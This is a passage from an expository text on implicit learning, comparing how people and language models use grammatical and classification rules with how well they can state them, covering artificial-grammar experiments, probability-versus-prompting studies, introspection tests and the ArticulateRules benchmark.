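Dienes and colleagues tested whether these answers could explain the sorting by using them to predict it. For each test string, they went through the letters in order, adding the person's confidence rating if the person had accepted that letter at that point and subtracting it if the person had rejected it. They divided the total by the length of the string and predicted that the person would call the string grammatical if the result was above that person's own average. The predicted accuracies were 63% and 59%, very close to how accurately people had actually sorted.

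Allen and Reber had maintained that people are not aware of which features of a string lead them to accept or reject it. Dienes and colleagues took their own result as evidence against this, since people could judge the parts of a string separately when asked about them. But people could not come up with these judgements unprompted. Their answers about single letters also fell short of a statement of the rules, because it took the experimenters' questions and a formula to turn those answers into a way of sorting strings.

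### Looking for the rules did not help

Perhaps the volunteers reported so few rules because nobody had told them to look for any. In a second experiment, with 60 new volunteers, Dienes and colleagues told half of them at the start that the strings followed complex rules and that it would help to work them out. They gave the other half the usual memory instructions. Two thirds of each group also had to call out a random digit every two seconds while they studied the strings.

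Searching for the rules made no reliable difference to sorting, the next-letter answers or the rules that people reported afterwards. The digit task lowered sorting accuracy from 69% to 62%, and the accuracy of the reported rules from 57% to 52%. Overall, the 60 volunteers sorted 65% of the strings correctly and their reported rules were 54% accurate, nearly the same gap as before.

The digit task harmed both the knowledge people could state and the knowledge they could use but not state. Dienes and colleagues had hoped that it might affect only one, which would have suggested two separate kinds of knowledge. They concluded that their results fit a single body of knowledge that people can use in sorting but only partly retrieve when asked an open question. Recognising something is generally easier than recalling it, especially when there is a lot to recall, and volunteers in these experiments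 may have picked up many weak associations between letters. They may have failed to report some of these for the same reason that people fail to recall the names of old classmates they would recognise on a list.

### A rule that some people could state

People can sometimes state the rules of an artificial grammar. In *Comparing feedforward and recurrent neural network architectures with human behavior in artificial grammar learning*, Alamia, Gauducheau and colleagues (2020) tested 56 people, each on one of four grammars, and trained neural networks on the same strings. Two grammars were finite-state. In the other two, ten letters formed five pairs, and the second half of each string depended on the first.

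Suppose that P is paired with T, and N with H. In one of these grammars, the second half replaces each letter of the first half with its partner and reverses the order, so PPN continues as HTT. In the other, the order stays the same, so PPN continues as TTH. In the theory of computation, both grammars are more complex than finite-state ones. To check a mirrored string of any length, a machine has to store the whole first half, and a finite-state grammar has no memory beyond its current state.

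The participants sorted 480 strings. Each string turned green if they sorted it correctly and red if they didn't, but nobody told them there were rules. The experimenters then questioned them about the rules and asked them to write down any they knew. The participants had learned to sort better than chance on all four grammars.

| Grammar | People tested | People who stated the rules correctly |
|---|---|---|
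| Finite-state, four letters | 15 | 0 |
| Finite-state, five letters | 15 | 0 |
| Paired letters, reversed order | 15 | 3 |
| Paired letters, same order | 11 | 3 |

None of the 30 people who learned a finite-state grammar could report even part of its rules. All six successes came from the grammars that rank as more complex. One likely reason is that these grammars are easier to describe. A single sentence describes the reversed grammar, once somebody has noticed the pairs, whereas the five-letter grammar at the start of this section takes a table with ten arrows. The comparison is rough because each group was so small, but it suggests that whether people can state a rule depends on how short the statement is, not only on how hard the rule is for a machine.

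The six who stated the rules could also point to the wrong letter in seven new ungrammatical strings. The other 20 people who learned a paired-letter grammar could not, although as a group they had learned to sort strings better than chance. They may have been using a cruder rule. In the reversed grammar, the first and last letters are always partners, so someone could reject many ungrammatical strings by checking only those two, but often couldn't find the wrong letter in the rest. Unlike Dienes and colleagues, Alamia and colleagues did not apply people's wrong or partial rules to the strings, so some of the 20 may have described fairly well what they were doing.

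Near the end of the session, the experimenters gave people a sheet explaining the grammar to consult while they sorted 20 more strings. Accuracy rose on all four grammars, even excluding the six people who already knew the rules. People had therefore never learned at least part of what they failed to report, since anyone who had been following the full grammar without being able to state it should have gained little from reading it.

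## Is the unstated knowledge unconscious, or only hard to express?

Reber took people's poor accounts of a grammar as a sign that they were unaware of much of what they had learned. But people can be aware of something and still leave it out, because they forget it, are too unsure of it to mention it or don't think of it as a rule. In the 1980s some psychologists began to argue that this was happening in Reber's experiments. They thought that people learned many small facts about the letters, such as that V often comes before X, and were aware of these facts, but could not state the grammar because they had never learned it.

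### Marking the letters

In *A case of syntactical learning and judgment*, Dulany, Carlson and Dewey (1984) had people explain their judgements with hardly any words. Fifty students studied strings from Reber and Allen's five-letter grammar. As they sorted new strings, they underlined the part that made a string grammatical or crossed out the part that made it ungrammatical.

Dulany and colleagues treated each mark as a small rule and worked out how often it was right. If a student crossed out RT in VXRT, the rule would be that strings containing RT are ungrammatical, which is true of all four such test strings. A student who underlined VR would have a worse rule, because only 10 of the 17 test strings containing VR are grammatical. The average quality of a student's rules predicted how many strings the student sorted correctly, and left no significant part of the score unexplained. The prediction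 was this good only when the rules also specified where in the string the letters stood. Dulany and colleagues concluded that the students were following personal sets of conscious rules, each covering few strings and many of them unreliable.

Reber and two co-authors objected in 1985 that marking a string is a kind of recognition, which may also draw on implicit knowledge. A student who merely feels that MVRTR looks odd still has to mark some part of it, and may well mark the right part. In *On Consciousness in Syntactic Learning and Judgment*, Dulany, Carlson and Dewey (1985) replied that awareness should be assessed at the moment of judgment, not by recall. That is a fair point about memory, but a mark still gives less information than a stated rule. Perruchet and Pacteau (1990) point out in *Synthetic Grammar Learning* that someone who crosses out the T in MVRTR may think that T is never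 allowed, that it cannot come fourth, or that it cannot follow R.

### Knowing which letters go together

Perruchet and Pacteau suspected that people mostly learn pairs of adjacent letters. Five letters can form 25 pairs, and the 20 strings that people usually study from this grammar contain 14 of them. One ungrammatical string in the standard test, MMVRX, contains MM, which never appears in the study strings. Another, XTTTTV, contains only pairs that do appear there (XT, TT and TV), but no grammatical string starts with X. Someone who had learned the 14 pairs and the two possible first letters, M and V, would reject both strings. They would sort 49 of the 50 test strings correctly and miss only VRRRM, in which VR comes too early. A high score on this test is therefore weak evidence that someone has learned the whole grammar.

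Perruchet and Pacteau tested whether pairs were enough by giving 30 students a list of separate letter pairs to study, while 59 others studied the usual strings. The students with the list could not have known which letters can start a string, so the fairest comparison leaves out test strings that began with a wrong letter. On the remaining strings, the students who had seen only pairs scored 61% and the others 59%.

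In a second experiment, all the ungrammatical strings had acceptable first and last letters. Half contained a forbidden pair, such as XX in VXXV. The rest contained only permitted pairs, but one was in the wrong place, as in VRXV. Students rejected strings with a forbidden pair about 20 percentage points more often than grammatical strings, but strings with a misplaced pair only 7 points more often. They had learned something about position, since students who had studied random strings showed no difference. Most of what they had learned about position seemed to concern the first pair.

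None of this shows that people are aware of the pairs, so Perruchet and Pacteau had 58 other students study the strings and then rate, on a six-point scale, how sure they were that each of the 25 pairs had appeared in them. The average rating was 4.4 for pairs they had seen and 3.3 for the others. Perruchet and Pacteau then simulated sorters who rejected any string containing a pair they did not recognise, and these did about as well as the real sorters in the first experiment. The match is less impressive than it sounds because different students provided the ratings and the sorting, and Perruchet and Pacteau adjusted the cutoff for recognising a pair so that the simulation would reject a realistic number of strings. They later conceded, with Jorge Gallego, that such results show only that conscious knowledge could account for the sorting, not that people use it.

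That concession comes from *A Reinterpretation of Some Earlier Evidence for Abstractiveness of Implicitly Acquired Knowledge* (Perruchet, Gallego and Pacteau, 1992), which mainly responds to Reber's argument that people learn more than fragments. Reber and Lewis had shown people 15 of the 43 strings that another grammar allowed, then asked them to unscramble the other 28. The frequency of each letter pair in people's answers barely correlated with its frequency in the 15 strings they had studied (0.04), but correlated strongly with its frequency in all 43 (0.72). Reber inferred that people had grasped the grammar's deep structure. But the scrambled strings limited which letters people could use, which pushed their answers towards the pairs in the 28 strings they had not seen. The same pattern appeared when Perruchet and colleagues gave people only a list of letter pairs to study.

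Memory for examples might explain why people in Reber's 1969 experiment still did better than chance after the letters changed, which knowledge of letter pairs alone cannot explain. Someone who remembers CVC could accept DJD because it looks similar, without having formed a rule about repeated letters while studying.

### Two conditions for calling knowledge unconscious

*Implicit learning: Below the subjective threshold* (Dienes and Berry, 1997) discusses two conditions that the psychologists David Shanks and Mark St John set for tests of awareness in 1994. The test must measure the knowledge that people use in the task. It must also be sensitive enough to detect all the relevant conscious knowledge. Otherwise, people might do worse on the test than on the task only because the test is harder.

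Asking people for the rules of a grammar fails the first condition if they have learned only pairs of letters. An experiment that Chan reported in 1992 shows how easily better questions can fail it too. Chan replaced the letters with symbols that are hard to name. When people sorted whole strings, they were sensitive to the symbols in the middle, but when Chan asked about pairs of symbols, or which symbol could come next, they showed knowledge only of the beginnings and ends. People may have learned something about whole strings, such as whether they were symmetrical. Questions about pairs would not bring that out, so the results may not show unconscious knowledge of the middle, even though they appear to.

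Free report does not easily meet the second condition, because people can leave out anything they are unsure of, but must answer when sorting. Shanks and St John concluded that nobody had satisfactorily demonstrated unconscious learning. Dienes and Berry accepted that forced-choice tests reveal what people know about an artificial grammar, at least when the test uses letters.

However, a more sensitive test may also pick up unconscious knowledge. Perruchet and Pacteau acknowledged that people may recognise a pair because it is easier to read, without remembering that they have seen it. Recognition tests could then make people seem more aware than they are. Psychologists also disagree about what sorting measures. Dienes and colleagues note that Reber treated it as a measure of implicit knowledge, while another team used it to measure explicit knowledge in a different task.

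### Right answers that feel like guesses

Dienes and Berry preferred to ask whether people know that they know, and described two criteria for this. Knowledge is unconscious by the guessing criterion if people beat chance on answers they believe are guesses. It is unconscious by the zero-correlation criterion if people are no more confident when they are right than when they are wrong.

Some results meet these criteria. Chan found that people who had memorised strings were about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. People who had searched for rules were equally accurate, but their confidence was a much better guide to whether they were right. In 1995, Dienes and three co-authors found that people sorted well above chance even when they thought they were guessing. They also found that calling out random digits during the test reduced accuracy only on answers in which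 people had some confidence. If that result holds up, the guessing criterion separates two kinds of knowledge that work differently, rather than just picking out answers that people are reluctant to express confidence in.

Other results are less clear. Manza and Reber, using different strings, found that people were more confident when they were right. Van den Bos and Poletiek (2015), in *Learning simple and complex artificial grammars in the presence of a semantic reference field*, compared 36 people who memorised strings with 36 who had to decode them as descriptions of trains. For example, NRXTZ meant a wagon with a yellow triangle followed by one with a blue rectangle and an orange stripe. When they had little confidence, the memorisers were right 62% of the time and the decoders 51%. People who had seen no strings were right 50% of the time, but the difference between them and the memorisers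 was only marginally significant. The decoders were more confident when they were right.

Even the memorisers' 62% does not quite meet the guessing criterion, because Van den Bos and Poletiek counted the two lowest ratings on a five-point scale as guesses, and someone with a slight hunch might well choose the second. The zero-correlation criterion has a different weakness, because it depends on finding no relationship between confidence and accuracy. The memorisers were 0.13 points more confident when right than when wrong, compared with 0.27 for the decoders and 0.01 for the untrained group. The study found no reliable difference between the memorisers and the untrained group, but a larger study might.

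Both criteria also fail to show whether a person can state the rule behind a judgement. A native speaker may be certain that "red big ball" sounds wrong and have no idea why. By either criterion, this judgement is conscious. Dienes and Ryan Scott later distinguished judgement knowledge (that a string is grammatical) from structural knowledge (what makes it so). Confidence ratings measure judgement knowledge. Conversely, as Dienes and Berry point out, someone could state a correct rule but offer it only as a guess.

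### Patients who forget the strings

Studies of amnesia provide evidence that does not depend on confidence. In *Artificial Grammar Learning Depends on Implicit Acquisition of Both Abstract and Exemplar-Specific Information* (1996), Knowlton and Squire tested 11 patients with severe memory problems, who on average could recall nothing of a short story after a delay. The patients and 18 people with normal memory went through 23 letter strings twice, reproducing them, and then sorted new ones. The patients accepted 63% of the grammatical strings and 44% of the ungrammatical ones, compared with 64% and 42% for the people with normal memory.

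Both groups were also more likely to accept strings made of two- or three-letter groups that had been common in the study strings. Knowlton and Squire therefore tested whether people could recognise these letter groups. (An earlier experiment from the same laboratory had tested memory for whole strings, which people may not need for sorting.) Nine of the patients got 58% right, and 12 new people with normal memory got 67%. Knowlton and Squire concluded that people do not rely on conscious memory of letter groups when they sort.

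The argument depends on comparing the patients with people who have normal memory. The patients recognised letter groups about as accurately as they sorted strings (59% correct), so their scores alone do not show that they used knowledge they could not recognise. The stronger evidence is that people with normal memory recognised the groups much better than the patients did but sorted strings only slightly better (61%). With so few patients, though, the study could have missed a modest difference in sorting, and in the earlier experiment the patients had scored a little lower (63% against 67%). Amnesia also mainly damages memory for past events, so a patient who cannot remember seeing VX may still be aware, when looking at a string, that VX seems right.

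### What would untrained people score?

To judge whether people know more than they think, we need to know what they would score without having learned anything, which is not always 50%. Rolf Reber (not Arthur Reber) and Perruchet (2003), in *The use of control groups in artificial grammar learning*, list 16 groups of untrained people whose scores range from 45% to 60%. Repeated letters, for example, can make a string look regular to someone who has never seen the grammar. In Dulany and colleagues' 1984 study, untrained students scored 56%, while one of the trained groups scored 63%. That trained group seems to have learned nearly twice as much if its score is compared with 50% (a difference of 13 points) rather than with the untrained students' score (7 points).

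Subtracting the untrained group's score from the trained group's can also mislead. Suppose that untrained people score 40% because they trust a misleading feature, and trained people score 50%. The trained people may only have stopped trusting that feature, without learning anything about the grammar. In a reply, Dienes and Altmann defined learning broadly enough to include becoming more in line with the experimenter's grammar. By that definition, the trained people might count as having learned, but their score would not show that they had hidden knowledge of the rules.

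Some researchers have tried to detect learning without asking people for judgements. Jenkins, Leung and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing processing-based measures of implicit statistical learning*, had people click on words or pictures as quickly as they could. In one experiment, a sequence that began with the nonsense word "bek" always ended with "jat", so people who had learned this should have clicked on "jat" faster. Two earlier studies had found such an effect, but Jenkins and colleagues found little evidence of learning in any of their three experiments. They suggest that the task is a poor measure of implicit learning. Their results make the earlier findings less secure, though they don't show that people cannot learn such patterns.

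In *Implicit learning of unfamiliar tone sandhi patterns in lexical recognition*, Zou and Luo (2025) used a rule from the Tianjin dialect of Mandarin, in which syllables with certain falling tones take a rising tone before a low falling one. Twenty-seven speakers from Beijing learned invented words whose tones followed this rule while they concentrated on word order. Afterwards, two could describe the tone rule. When the tones broke the rule, the other 25 rejected 59% of familiar phrases and 57% of new combinations of familiar words, but only 39% of phrases with new nouns.

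Zou and Luo took 50% as chance and concluded that the learning did not extend to new nouns. However, participants rejected only 5% of phrases with new nouns when the tones and word order were correct, so they were clearly sensitive to the difference between correct and rule-breaking phrases. The study had no comparison group that learned the words without hearing the rule, so it is unclear how much of this sensitivity came from learning the rule. It is also unclear how unaware the participants were. Their confidence in judging the rule-breaking phrases was not related to their accuracy, but Zou and Luo took their response times as a sign that the participants had noticed the tones without working out the rule.

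### What free report still leaves out

The evidence that people have unconscious knowledge of artificial grammars is suggestive but disputed, partly because researchers define "unconscious" differently. Shanks and St John don't count knowledge as unconscious if a suitable forced-choice test can bring it out. Augusto (2011), in *Unconscious knowledge*, counts knowledge as unconscious if people use it without knowing they have it. If a person picks the right letter and calls it a guess, their knowledge would be conscious by Shanks and St John's definition but unconscious by Augusto's.

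There is a gap between using a rule and stating it, whether the unstated knowledge is unconscious or only hard to express. The sceptics narrowed the gap by giving people a string to mark or a list of pairs to rate, which made the relevant knowledge much easier to find. People still leave out much of what they use when they are asked an open question.

The same gap appears in tasks without letter strings. In one, people manage an imaginary sugar factory and try to hold its output steady by changing the number of workers, although output also depends on what the factory produced last time. Dienes and Berry report that Stanley and colleagues, in a 1989 study, repeatedly asked people for instructions as they practised this task. When someone's control of the task suddenly improved, their instructions became useful to other people only about 40 trials later.

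## Do language models describe grammar the way they use it?

If a language model's weights are public, anyone can compute how likely it is to produce each word at each point in a text, which researchers cannot observe in people. Researchers can test the model's grammar by comparing the probabilities it gives to a minimal pair, meaning a grammatical sentence and an ungrammatical one that differ as little as possible. They can also ask the model which sentence is better.

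A language model's probability for a sentence is the product of its probabilities for each word given the words before it. "The keys to the cabinet are on the desk" and "The keys to the cabinet is on the desk" share their first five words. If a model then gives "are" a probability of 6% and "is" 2%, and "on the desk" is equally likely after either verb, the model is three times as likely to produce the grammatical sentence as the ungrammatical one.

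To ask the model instead, we label the sentences 1 and 2 and compare the probabilities of the answers "1" and "2". We then swap the sentences and ask again. The results might look like this (all the numbers are invented):

| Test | Sentence with "are" | Sentence with "is" |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the verb after "The keys to the cabinet" | 6% | 2% |
| Probability of choosing the sentence, "are" listed first | 70% | 30% |
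| Probability of choosing the sentence, "are" listed second | 40% | 60% |

This model is more likely to answer "1" in both orders, so it leans towards whichever sentence comes first. It still slightly favours the grammatical sentence (55% to 45%) when the two orders are averaged.

The first test needs pairs because probability also depends on length, meaning and how common the words are. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) give the ungrammatical example "The key to the cabinets are on the table". People are probably more likely to write this than a long, grammatical sentence about a key too rusty to fit its keyhole. Comparing two nearly identical sentences removes most of these differences.

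Neither test asks the model to state a rule. Asking which sentence is better requires only a judgment, which native speakers can easily give even when they can't explain it. If a model's judgments don't match its own use of language, its explanations are unlikely to match it much better.

### Early models did worse when asked

Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared direct probability measurements with prompting on six models, three from the small Flan-T5 family and three versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. In the simplest task, they measured the probability a model gave to the right word as the completion of a sentence, then put the same unfinished sentence inside a question about which word was most likely to come next. If a model's answers matched its predictions perfectly, the probabilities would be the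 same both times. In other tasks, the models chose between two words (the archer released the "arrow" or the "interview"), judged single sentences, or chose between the sentences in a minimal pair.

Hu and Levy found that measuring models' probabilities nearly always gave results at least as good as asking the models questions. Most models judged grammar better when given two sentences to compare than when given one at a time. The models' answers followed their probabilities less closely as the questions became less like plain word prediction.

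Some researchers had asked models about grammar and concluded from the wrong answers that the models lacked grammatical knowledge. Hu and Levy replied that answering a question about a sentence is an extra task, which a model can fail even if its probabilities are right. They suggested treating the probabilities as a model's competence and its answers as performance, borrowing Chomsky's distinction between what speakers know and what they do on a particular occasion. In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) found that the gap between the two tests shrinks as models become larger and more capable.

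### Why compare a model with other models?

Even if a model's answers match its probabilities, it may not be reporting on itself. Any good model of English gives "the keys are" a higher probability than "the keys is", and can also identify the correct one. Its answers will also predict the probabilities of other good models, just as one English speaker's judgements predict what another will say. Evidence that a model has access to itself must go beyond what an outsider could work out. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger. We know our own hunger directly, but have to infer other people's from their behaviour or what they tell us.

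In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) tested whether a model's answers predict its own probabilities better than they predict those of very similar models. They used 1,048 minimal pairs and 21 open models from the Llama, Qwen, OLMo and Mistral families, ranging from 1.5 billion to 405 billion weights. Of their eight wordings of the question, five asked which sentence was better, grammatical or acceptable, and three asked what the model would produce.

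For each pair, they used differences between logarithms to calculate how strongly the probabilities favoured one sentence and how strongly the answers did. In the invented example above, the result for the probabilities is ln(6/2), or about 1.1. The result for the answers is the average of ln(70/30) and ln(40/60), or about 0.2. They then correlated each model's answers with the probabilities of every model, including its own.

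The models were accurate on both tests, but they often got different pairs wrong on each. Song and colleagues measured the agreement between the tests with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if two tests agree only as often as expected by chance, given their overall results, and 1 if they always agree. They found a kappa of about 0.25. If a model got 90% of the pairs right on each test, the tests would agree on 82% of the pairs if the mistakes were unrelated, and on only about 87% with a kappa of 0.25. The model would get right on one test about two thirds of the pairs it got wrong on the other.

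The answers also showed no sign of access to the model's own probabilities. The most similar models in the study were versions of OLMo trained on the same data in different random orders. On the 294 pairs on which the 21 models did not all agree, an OLMo model's answers had an average correlation of 0.145 with the probabilities of other OLMo models and 0.134 with its own. On the full set of pairs, both correlations were 0.36. Across all 21 models, a model's answers tended to predict the probabilities of similar models better than those of dissimilar ones, with no further advantage in predicting its own.

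Shared knowledge of English may have hidden a small advantage, so Song and colleagues also asked models which of two words better continued a string of random words. Because this question has no right answer, a model that could consult its own probabilities would have been more likely to stand out. None of the results showed such an advantage.

The low correlations are stronger evidence against accurate self-reporting than the comparison between near-identical models. Perfect reporting would have produced correlations close to 1, but on the 294 pairs no model's answers had a correlation above 0.25 with its own probabilities. The comparison is less decisive because, if two versions of OLMo have almost the same probabilities, a model that reported its own perfectly would predict the other's almost as well.

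The questions are also a problem, because most of them were about English, not about the model, and the main analysis averaged over all eight. A model that could report its own tendencies might still not use that ability when asked which sentence is grammatical. Song and colleagues point out that their result is null and that larger or closed models might do better. They also did no extra training, whereas *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) reported an advantage in models trained to predict their own behaviour.

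### What has changed in newer models

Hu and Levy found that models do worse when asked about grammar than when tested by the probabilities they assign to sentences, but this no longer holds for many larger models. In Song and colleagues' study, models with at least 70 billion weights did better when asked, while the smaller ones did better by probability. Pasternak (2026), in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, found that some newer models with only 12 to 31 billion weights also did better when asked.

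Pasternak tested 17 models from the Gemma 4, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families on sentences whose meaning depends on emphasis. Suppose Mary gave her teacher a book and her friend a book, and gave away nothing else. Then "Mary only gave her teacher a BOOK" is true and "Mary only gave her TEACHER a book" is false. All the models beat chance when judged by the probabilities they assigned. When asked to choose between the sentences, the small models did worse, but three of the larger Gemma 4 models did much better, and the best of them was right 95% of the time.

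Pasternak argues that models rarely emphasise words unprompted, so both sentences are unlikely and their probabilities are a poor guide to which one fits. To test this, Pasternak replaced the capitals and italics with random symbols, which made the sentences even stranger. Accuracy generally fell on both tests, but it fell further on the one that compared probabilities. So a model can tell two sentences apart when asked, even when its probabilities don't reflect the difference.

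Wang and colleagues found something similar in six models with 1 to 9 billion weights. They trained a simple classifier to tell ordinary sentences from garbled ones using only each model's internal activity. On standard tests of English grammar, the classifier separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences better than the model's probabilities did. It was worse than the probabilities at telling plausible sentences from implausible ones, so it seems to have picked up something closer to grammar itself.

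This complicates Song and colleagues' result. Their models' answers may have differed from the probabilities partly because the answers reflected grammar, while the probabilities also reflected meaning and word frequency. Pasternak suggests that answers may also draw on what a model uses to interpret a sentence, and probabilities on what it uses to produce one, rather like comprehension and production in people. If so, the answers would still be evidence of the model's knowledge of language, but not of how it writes.

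Many small models still can't answer consistently when asked to choose between two sentences. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (Babarytskyi, Babarytskyi and Savanevych, 2026) tested 19 open models with up to 12 billion weights on 1,444 Ukrainian sentence pairs. Ten of them gave the same letter on more than 95% of the pairs, whichever sentence it stood for, so their answers were almost useless as a measure of grammatical knowledge. Only four models chose the same sentence in both orders on more than 60% of pairs, which was often enough for a meaningful comparison.

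Three of those four were about equally accurate on both tests. The fourth, a Gemma 3 model, was right by probability but wrong when asked on 10.4% of the pairs, and the reverse on 6.9%. Babarytskyi and colleagues conclude that the gap between using and stating the norm is neither universal nor large. However, a model can be equally accurate on both tests and still give conflicting answers. If it were right only by probability on 10% of pairs and only when asked on another 10%, the two tests would disagree on a fifth of the pairs.

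Asking models about grammar therefore mainly underestimates small models, but a model's answers can still differ from its probabilities on particular sentences. Pasternak did not test for introspection and leaves open whether it plays any part in these judgements. Many of the strongest models are hard to test because outsiders can question them but cannot compute their probabilities. OpenAI removed most access to the probabilities of one of its GPT-3.5 models two days before a conference accepted Hu and Levy's paper.

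### Models as linguists

Models have become good at stating rules of grammar. The 2025 version of *Large linguistic models* (Beguš, Dabkowski and Rhodes, 2023) compared OpenAI's o1, an early model that reasons step by step before answering, with three older models. One task was to draw the two structures of ambiguous sentences such as "Eliza wanted her cast out", which can mean that Eliza wanted a plaster cast removed or a woman expelled. o1 drew them correctly for 63% of the sentences, and none of the older models did so for more than a third.

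Beguš and colleagues also invented 30 small languages, each with one rule about its sounds, and gave the models 40 words from each. One language had words such as "affo", "amessi" and "hao". o1 correctly answered that fricatives (sounds like *f*, *s* and *h*) double between two vowels. Llama 3.1 answered that they double before any vowel, but the *h* in "hao" comes before a vowel and stays single. o1 worked out where the rule applies in 19 of the 30 languages, while each of the other models did so in fewer than five.

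Later models have gone much further. In the International Linguistics Olympiad, school students use examples to work out the rules of languages they have probably never seen, such as Komnzo and Iquito. They then apply the rules to translate new sentences, and also earn points for explaining them. Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues (2026), in *The IOL-AI Challenge*, gave models the 2026 problems before they were published. The official jury gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 a score that would have earned a gold medal.

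This is the kind of rule-stating that people mostly failed at in Reber's experiments, but it does not show that a model has access to its own grammar. o1 had never used the invented languages and had to work out their rules from the 40 words in its prompt. Human linguists also work from examples and can write the grammar of a language they do not speak by questioning people who do. When Chomsky analysed "persuade" and "expect", he could use his own judgements as evidence, but he still had to work out a rule that explained them.

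With English, a model can also draw on what people have written about the language. The Gradient's *What Do LLMs Know About Linguistics?* describes how GPT-NeoX, an open model, learned to label nouns, verbs and other parts of speech from a few examples in its prompt. The researchers searched its training data and found many sentences that people had already labelled this way. When they shuffled the labels in the prompt, the model often gave the standard label anyway. A model that explains English grammar correctly may therefore be repeating explanations from its training data, as a person might repeat the rule for adjective order after learning it from a linguist.

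Beguš and colleagues leave open whether models can analyse their own grammar. Testing this would require a rule on which a model's usage differs from the textbook. Ukrainian has one. The standard language requires a special form of a name for addressing someone, so Oleh becomes "Olezhe". On average, the 19 models in Babarytskyi and colleagues' study gave the required form the higher probability in only 15% of the pairs that tested it.

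One of them, a version of Lapa that its developers had adapted to Ukrainian, gave the required form of address a higher probability in 58% of those 300 pairs. When asked which sentence was standard Ukrainian, it got 98.6% of all 1,444 pairs right. That is only about 20 mistakes, so it must have chosen the required form in at least 93% of the 300 pairs. Its choices changed with the order of the sentences on 43% of all the pairs, so the averaged score may overstate its accuracy. Still, Lapa seems to identify the textbook form more reliably than it favours it. Babarytskyi and colleagues did not ask which form the model itself would use. To describe its own grammar accurately, it would have to answer that it often uses the plain name.

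## Can language models state a rule they classify by?

When a model explains English grammar, it may be repeating a textbook. Experimenters can avoid this by making up a rule, as Reber did with letters, and showing the model only examples of it. *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?* (Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans, 2024) does this with short strings of words. Its test, ArticulateRules, measures how well a model sorts strings by a simple rule and how often it can state that rule. The researchers finished most of the work by June 2023, so the results are about GPT-3 and GPT-4, which are now old models.

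### Sorting strings of words

Each prompt begins with a statement that strings matching a certain pattern are labelled "True" and all others "False", and that the pattern is simple enough to explain in plain English. Dozens of labelled strings follow, then one without a label. For the rule "contains the word 'lizard'", a prompt might include the strings below, which are invented but resemble the real ones.

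| String | Label | Rival rule that the string excludes |
|---|---|---|
| lizard river open cloud door | True | |
| chief warm table run lizard | True | Starts with "lizard" |
| glass LIZARD paper hill cold | False | Contains "lizard", with or without capitals |
| farm reptile sugar blue king | False | Mentions a reptile |
| light lizard | True | Contains "lizard" and has five words |
| Please label this string True. | False | Contains "lizard" or asks for the label "True" |
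| north lizard sleep coat grass | ? | |

ArticulateRules has 29 types of rule, and experimenters can make many rules of each type by changing the words. The simplest types require a string to contain, start with or end with a certain word. Others require a digit, a French word, a word that appears at least a certain number of times, or two words in a particular order. Some combine conditions, such as containing one of two words but not both. The two types that GPT-3 did worst on require all the words to be in alphabetical or reverse alphabetical order.

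An ordinary string has five items, mostly common English words in lower case. Sherburn and colleagues also altered strings in 15 ways, for example by misspelling a word, translating it, adding spaces inside it or replacing it with a synonym. Without the altered strings, nobody could tell whether the rule "contains the word 'dog'" covers "DOG". Half of the examples in these prompts were altered, and if the final string was altered too, it was in a way not shown in the examples. Rival rules in the style of Kripke's quaddition, such as "contains 'lizard' or 'zyrpluk'", can still fit the same examples.

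The experimenters test whether a model can state the rule by showing it the same kind of examples and asking for the pattern. In the multiple-choice test, the model picks between two rules, only one of which fits all the examples. In the free test, it answers in its own words. Sherburn and colleagues accepted paraphrases, and would also have accepted an unexpected rule if it described how the model labelled both ordinary and altered strings. They checked 200 of the 480 free answers by hand and found no such rule. Every wrong answer they read contradicted examples in the prompt.

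### GPT-4 could often state the rule

For each model, Sherburn and colleagues chose the three rule types on which it labelled ordinary strings best, and ran the other tests on those three. Ada, Babbage and Curie are smaller versions of GPT-3. Guessing would score about 50% on every test except the free test, where it would score about zero.

| Model | Ordinary strings labelled correctly | Altered strings labelled correctly | Rule chosen correctly from two | Rule stated correctly |
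|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 96% | 82% | 51% | 0% |
| Babbage | 92% | 73% | 51% | 0% |
| Curie | 94% | 76% | 44% | 1% |
| GPT-3 | 99% | 90% | 45% | 7% |
| GPT-4 | 100% | 93% | 100% | 72% |

Of the 96 free answers each model gave, Curie got one right, GPT-3 seven and GPT-4 69 (72%). GPT-4's score covers only the three of the 29 rule types it did best on, and it may well have done worse on the rest. The models' best types could also differ, so they may not have been tested on the same rules.

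The three smallest models labelled ordinary strings well but did much worse on altered ones. They were probably following looser rules than the intended ones, and if so, they could hardly have stated the intended rules. GPT-3 is a clearer example of a gap between using a rule and stating it. It labelled 90% of the altered strings correctly but stated the rule only 7% of the time and could not recognise it when given two options.

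GPT-4, like the people in earlier experiments, did better when it could choose from given answers. But it may not have already known the rules it failed to state, because it could have checked both options against the examples, much as Ayliff's students could search a list for a rule that fitted their corrections.

The improvement from GPT-3 to GPT-4 is also hard to interpret, because OpenAI trained GPT-4 to follow instructions, while the GPT-3 models in this comparison had only learned to continue text. Sherburn and colleagues thought this might explain some of the difference, but doubted that it explained everything, because GPT-3 still did badly after they gave it extra training.

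### Training GPT-3 to follow the rules and state them

Before fine-tuning, GPT-3 labelled more than 90% of ordinary strings correctly on only five of the 29 rule types. Rewording the prompt, adding examples and asking for step-by-step reasoning made little difference. Fine-tuning on 300 labelling problems raised the number of types to 20. Sherburn and colleagues then picked ten types and trained the model on another 500 problems with altered strings. The model then labelled more than 90% of both ordinary and altered strings correctly on all ten.

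This model gave a wrong answer all 200 times it was asked to state the rule. Each prompt still included 32 labelled examples, so the model did not have to recall the rule from training.

The fine-tuned model may not have been following exactly the intended rules. In a separate check, Sherburn and colleagues left one kind of alteration out of the training and tested the model on it. The model still labelled more than 90% of the new strings correctly on all ten rule types when the strings contained instructions, but on only six types when they had spaces inside words and three when they had formatting marks around words. However, Sherburn and colleagues would have counted an accurate description of a slightly different rule as correct, and they found no such description in the hundreds of answers they read.

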